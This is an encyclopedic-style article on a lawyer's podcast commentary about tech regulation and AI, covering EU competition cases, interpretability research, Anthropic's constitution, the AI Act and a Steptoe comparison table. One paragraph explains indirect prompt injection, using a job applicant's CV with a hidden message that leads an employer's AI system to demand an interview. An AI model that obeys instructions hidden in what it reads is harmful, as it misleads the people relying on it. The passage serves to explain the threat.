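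With Baker away, Shenk also argued in the episode that "it's not just the EU that is going after Big Tech". He cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the US Federal Trade Commission was considering an injunction to stop Facebook from integrating its apps, and Turkey's imminent 7.5% tax on digital services. This is a fair answer to some of Baker's jokes about Brussels, but it misses his main objection, which was to foreign governments setting the rules for American companies, especially rules on what Americans could read or say. Baker also wanted tougher treatment of Silicon Valley, and in September he had welcomed investigations of Facebook and Google by American states.

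### Later episodes

In the Cyberlaw Podcast episode of 1 February 2022, Shenk reported that US Treasury objections had forced Facebook to abandon its cryptocurrency, according to Baker's summary (Cyberlaw Podcast, 2022). He knew the technology from his own work, since LearnerShape was then building SkillsGraph on the Cardano blockchain.

He also returned to Hewlett-Packard's 2011 purchase of the British software company Autonomy. An English judge had just found Autonomy's founder, Mike Lynch, liable for fraud, and the British government had ordered his extradition to face criminal charges in the US. Baker called this a "long-delayed vindication" for Hewlett-Packard, but an American jury acquitted Lynch in 2024.

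Shenk's third story was Intel's victory in the EU's General Court, where he had once won a sanctions case. The court annulled a €1.06 billion fine that the European Commission had imposed on Intel in 2009 for using rebates to keep a rival's chips out of computers. Shenk and Baker agreed that only the European courts were preventing much more regulation of Silicon Valley. That was a reasonable view of competition law, and the EU's highest court upheld Intel's victory in 2024. But it does not fit data protection, where that court had struck down Safe Harbour and the Privacy Shield.

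In January 2024 he discussed the EU's Digital Markets Act, two months before Apple, Google and other large platforms had to comply with its main rules. The act bans certain practices in advance, such as ranking a platform's own products above those of its rivals, so the Commission does not have to prove that each practice harmed competition. It had spent more than a decade trying to prove such harm in its case against Intel.

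## Comments on AI and its regulation, 2023-2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring the podcast was covering language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, almost every week. Shenk discussed several of these stories. Most of the evidence for his opinions again comes from Baker's show notes.

On 25 April 2023, Shenk joined a panel on Google's efforts to protect its search business, the websites whose text was used to train tools like ChatGPT, and the chance that the GDPR would slow the technology down in Europe. Some panelists wanted better training data rather than more of it, but the podcast's notes don't name them (The Cyberlaw Podcast, 2023).

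### Explaining neurons and writing a constitution

Shenk opened the 16 May 2023 episode, "EUthanizing AI", by discussing three attempts to fix weaknesses in large language models. One, from OpenAI, concerned explaining what a model's neurons do. A language model contains many neurons, small units that each take in numbers and output another number, called the activation. A neuron's function develops during training rather than being set by a programmer, so researchers have to work out afterwards what it responds to.

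OpenAI handed that work to GPT-4, its best model at the time, and had it study the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019:

1. GPT-4 read passages marked with one neuron's activation at each word, and wrote a short description of what set the neuron off, such as "days of the week".
2. Using only that description, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations on other passages.
3. The researchers compared the predictions with the real activations. A score of 1 meant a perfect match, and a score near 0 meant that the description was useless.

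Of about 307,000 neurons, just over 1,000 got a description that scored 0.8 or better.

Shenk was "skeptical that this is a path forward", according to Baker's notes on Lawfare, which don't include Shenk's reasons. Baker added that it was nice to see someone trying. The scores were one good reason for doubt, since the method failed on most neurons of an old and simple model. Even an accurate description of a neuron explains little by itself, because a model's answer depends on many neurons working together.

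That October Jeffery Atik, another panellist, reported on the search by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, for "features", patterns of activity spread over many neurons. One feature responded to legal language. Anthropic had a language model write many of the descriptions, much as OpenAI had, and in 2025 it explained some of a model's individual answers by tracing chains of features through the model. Shenk's doubt therefore looks too strong if he meant the use of a model to write descriptions. If he meant the focus on single neurons, it is too early to judge, because in 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether it was better to explain neurons or features.

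In the project covered in the May episode, Anthropic taught a model how to behave using a "constitution", a list of principles it had written, drawing partly on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. AI companies had mostly taught models how to behave by paying people to compare their answers. In the first stage of Anthropic's method, the model answers a question, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it, and Anthropic trains it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model uses the same principles to pick the better of two answers, and further training favours the kind of answer it picks.

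Baker called this approach "more familiar and perhaps more likely to succeed" than OpenAI's, but didn't record whether Shenk agreed. The comparison is a little odd, since a model can follow written rules without anyone understanding how. Anthropic has kept the approach and published a much longer constitution in January 2026.

The last of the three was adapting a model that someone else had published, which let a small team avoid the cost of training one from scratch. Researchers at Stanford had done this that March with a model from Meta for less than $600. Baker thought this had worked surprisingly well, but wondered whether companies would keep publishing their models as competition grew. Meta released another, Llama 2, in July and let most businesses use it for free.

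### The reach of the AI Act

In May 2023, when the EU AI Act was still a draft, Baker wrote that he and Shenk doubted it would have the influence of the GDPR, at least outside Europe. Many countries had modelled privacy laws on the GDPR, and some companies had applied its rules to all their customers because one system was simpler to run than two.

Baker gave two reasons, though it is unclear whether he was also speaking for Shenk. He thought the EU had less power over foreign companies in AI than in data protection, because the act mainly governed what they could sell in Europe. They could design a product for other markets first and add the limits that Europe required at the end. In his view, the draft was also no longer coherent, because it had begun as a policy on high-risk systems and lawmakers had rushed to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's success.

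The first reason is weaker than it sounds. The final act also covers a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output. Some duties apply to how the model is made, such as publishing a summary of the training data, and a company can't easily meet those after the model is finished. The prediction itself has held up better. Colorado and South Korea passed broad AI laws in 2024 that, like the EU's act, set stricter rules for riskier systems. But Colorado later postponed its law, and the US government moved away from regulation.

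Shenk made other sharp remarks about Europe that year. In July, when Baker blamed EU technology policy for the continent's slow growth, Shenk said the slow growth was even making Brexit look good, according to The Cyberlaw Podcast. In October he said that Europe would not mind if its disinformation rules put social media companies out of business, because the industry was American. He sounds much closer to Baker here than in their 2019 arguments, though Baker was again summarising him.

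### ChatGPT's libels and Britain's light touch

In July 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, partly over ChatGPT's false statements about real people. Shenk explained the case, and he and Mark MacCarthy, who was about to publish a book on regulating digital industries, argued that the FTC was repeating the tactic that had made it the country's privacy regulator in practice. The US has no general federal privacy law, but the FTC has power over "deceptive" business practices. When a company broke the promises in its own privacy policy, the agency accused it of deception and usually obtained a settlement with conditions.

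Baker asked what libel by a chatbot had to do with protecting consumers. Shenk and MacCarthy replied that libel is a kind of deception, an answer Baker thought plausible. The argument is a stretch, because deception cases normally protect customers, and the person libeled may never have used ChatGPT. The FTC would have a better case if OpenAI had exaggerated its product's accuracy to users.

In October 2023, the UK's competition authorities wanted more access to the inner workings of AI systems. Shenk was sure this was part of a "light touch" that would make Britain a safe harbour in Europe for AI companies, rather than the start of strict regulation. He was right about the government of the day, which confirmed in February 2024 that it would leave AI to existing regulators for the time being and would not pass a new law.

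### Security guidelines and Meta's open models

Shenk next discussed AI on 5 December 2023, just after the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had published guidelines on secure AI development. The Centre wrote them with its American counterpart, and agencies from 18 countries had signed up to them. The guidelines are voluntary and cover the design, development, deployment and daily operation of AI systems. They advise developers to consider likely attacks before building anything, check where their data and software come from, protect the finished model from theft, and monitor it in use.

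In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Making the rubble bounce in Montana*, Baker called the guidelines a diplomatic "coup" because they had split the EU's members and attracted some Global South countries. He found them mostly unsurprising as security policy. He also complained that there was little reason yet for special rules to protect AI users, "since the threats are largely unformed". Shenk disagreed, but Baker's notes don't include his argument.

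Scott Shapiro, a guest on Baker's own podcast, had supplied a good argument for Shenk's view three months earlier, in September. He described indirect prompt attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system will later read. In one example from the show, a job applicant's CV leads the employer's software to a hidden message saying that the candidate must get an interview. The employer has done nothing wrong and may never notice. Ordinary security measures don't stop this easily, because the attack is plain text and the system is designed to read text. On this point Shenk had the better case, even if much of the guidelines' advice would apply to any software.

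Baker also complained that governments wanted "security from users" more than security for them. He meant that governments worried about what people might do with AI, whereas earlier technology policy had tried to protect people from attackers. The complaint doesn't fit these guidelines well, since they are mainly about protecting AI systems from attack, though it fairly describes rules meant to stop a chatbot from helping to build a weapon.

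Shenk also discussed why Meta released its models openly when Google and Microsoft did not. Anyone could download Llama 2's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own computers. Baker's notes again omit Shenk's explanation. The most likely reason is that Google and Microsoft sold access to AI models through their cloud services, so giving away a good one would have hurt their sales. Meta earned its money from advertising and had less to lose, as its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2024. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

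In the same episode, Shenk asked listeners for comments on his "recent AI research". The Volokh Conspiracy does not give the research's title, question or results, and no public source links his request to a particular publication.

In the January 2024 episode, other panellists covered the AI stories, including faked voices and images and New York City's law on automated hiring. Shenk's closest topic to AI was a proposal to make companies liable for insecure software. According to The Cyberlaw Podcast, he reminded Baker that they had written something similar twenty years earlier, and said that no part of the US was close to adopting it.

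### Steptoe's comparison of April 2024

Shenk's last known publication on AI for Steptoe is a comparison of the rules in the EU, the US and the UK. He was one of five authors, along with Anne-Gabrielle Haie, who had appeared with him on the podcast in May 2023, so it is not a statement of his views alone. These are the main contrasts in Steptoe's *Comparative Table on Approaches to AI Regulation*:

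| | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | AI Act, then close to adoption | President Biden's executive order of October 2023 | Government policy paper of February 2024 |
| Approach | One law for every sector, stricter as the risk rises | Instructions to federal agencies, sector by sector | Five principles for existing regulators to apply |
| Powerful general models | Legal duties, with more for models that pose "systemic risks" | Guidelines for models that could threaten security or public health | Voluntary testing, with binding rules likely later |
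| Open models | Partial exemption | Public consultation | Further talks with experts |
| Enforcement | Fines | No new penalties | No regime specific to AI |

Older laws still applied to companies despite the lack of new American penalties. In the first three months of 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought three AI-related cases over alleged fraud or misleading statements.

The table gives the maximum EU fine as €40 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but the €40 million figure comes from an earlier draft, and the final act sets it at €35 million. The table also omits the executive order's most direct requirement for companies, that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government.

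The lawyers used the definition of AI to show why these differences matter. The EU's definition covers a system that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives", while the American order referred only to "human-defined objectives". Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and the software has learned from past hiring records to prefer people without career breaks, though nobody told it to. The EU definition clearly covers the software even if that preference counts as its objective, because an implicit objective is enough. Under the American wording, a lawyer could argue about whether a human had defined the objective, though the employer's general aim of finding good staff would probably count as a human-defined objective. The UK had no general definition, so the answer could depend on the regulator.

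The EU's definition mattered most to the employer because it determines whether the act applies, and the act treats recruitment software as high-risk. The American order imposed few duties on an ordinary employer under any definition.

Steptoe's *A Comparative Analysis Of The EU, US And UK Approaches To AI* (2024) advised companies to prepare early by listing their coming obligations in each jurisdiction, revising their policies and procedures, and taking part that year in the debate over British rules. Law firms get work from this kind of advice. Its value turned out to depend heavily on the country.

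### The three sets of rules since then

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules, including those on recruitment software, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies that had prepared early were ready for the first deadlines, but some had spent money complying with the high-risk rules well before they needed to.

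Early preparation proved less useful in the US. The Steptoe lawyers had warned that any future president could revoke the executive order, and President Trump did so on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That April, his administration replaced Biden's guidance on federal agencies' use of AI. In December 2025, he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of light regulation.

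Britain's Labour government, elected in July 2024, promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, much as the February paper had anticipated, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Existing regulators continued to apply their own laws to AI, as Shenk had expected in 2023.
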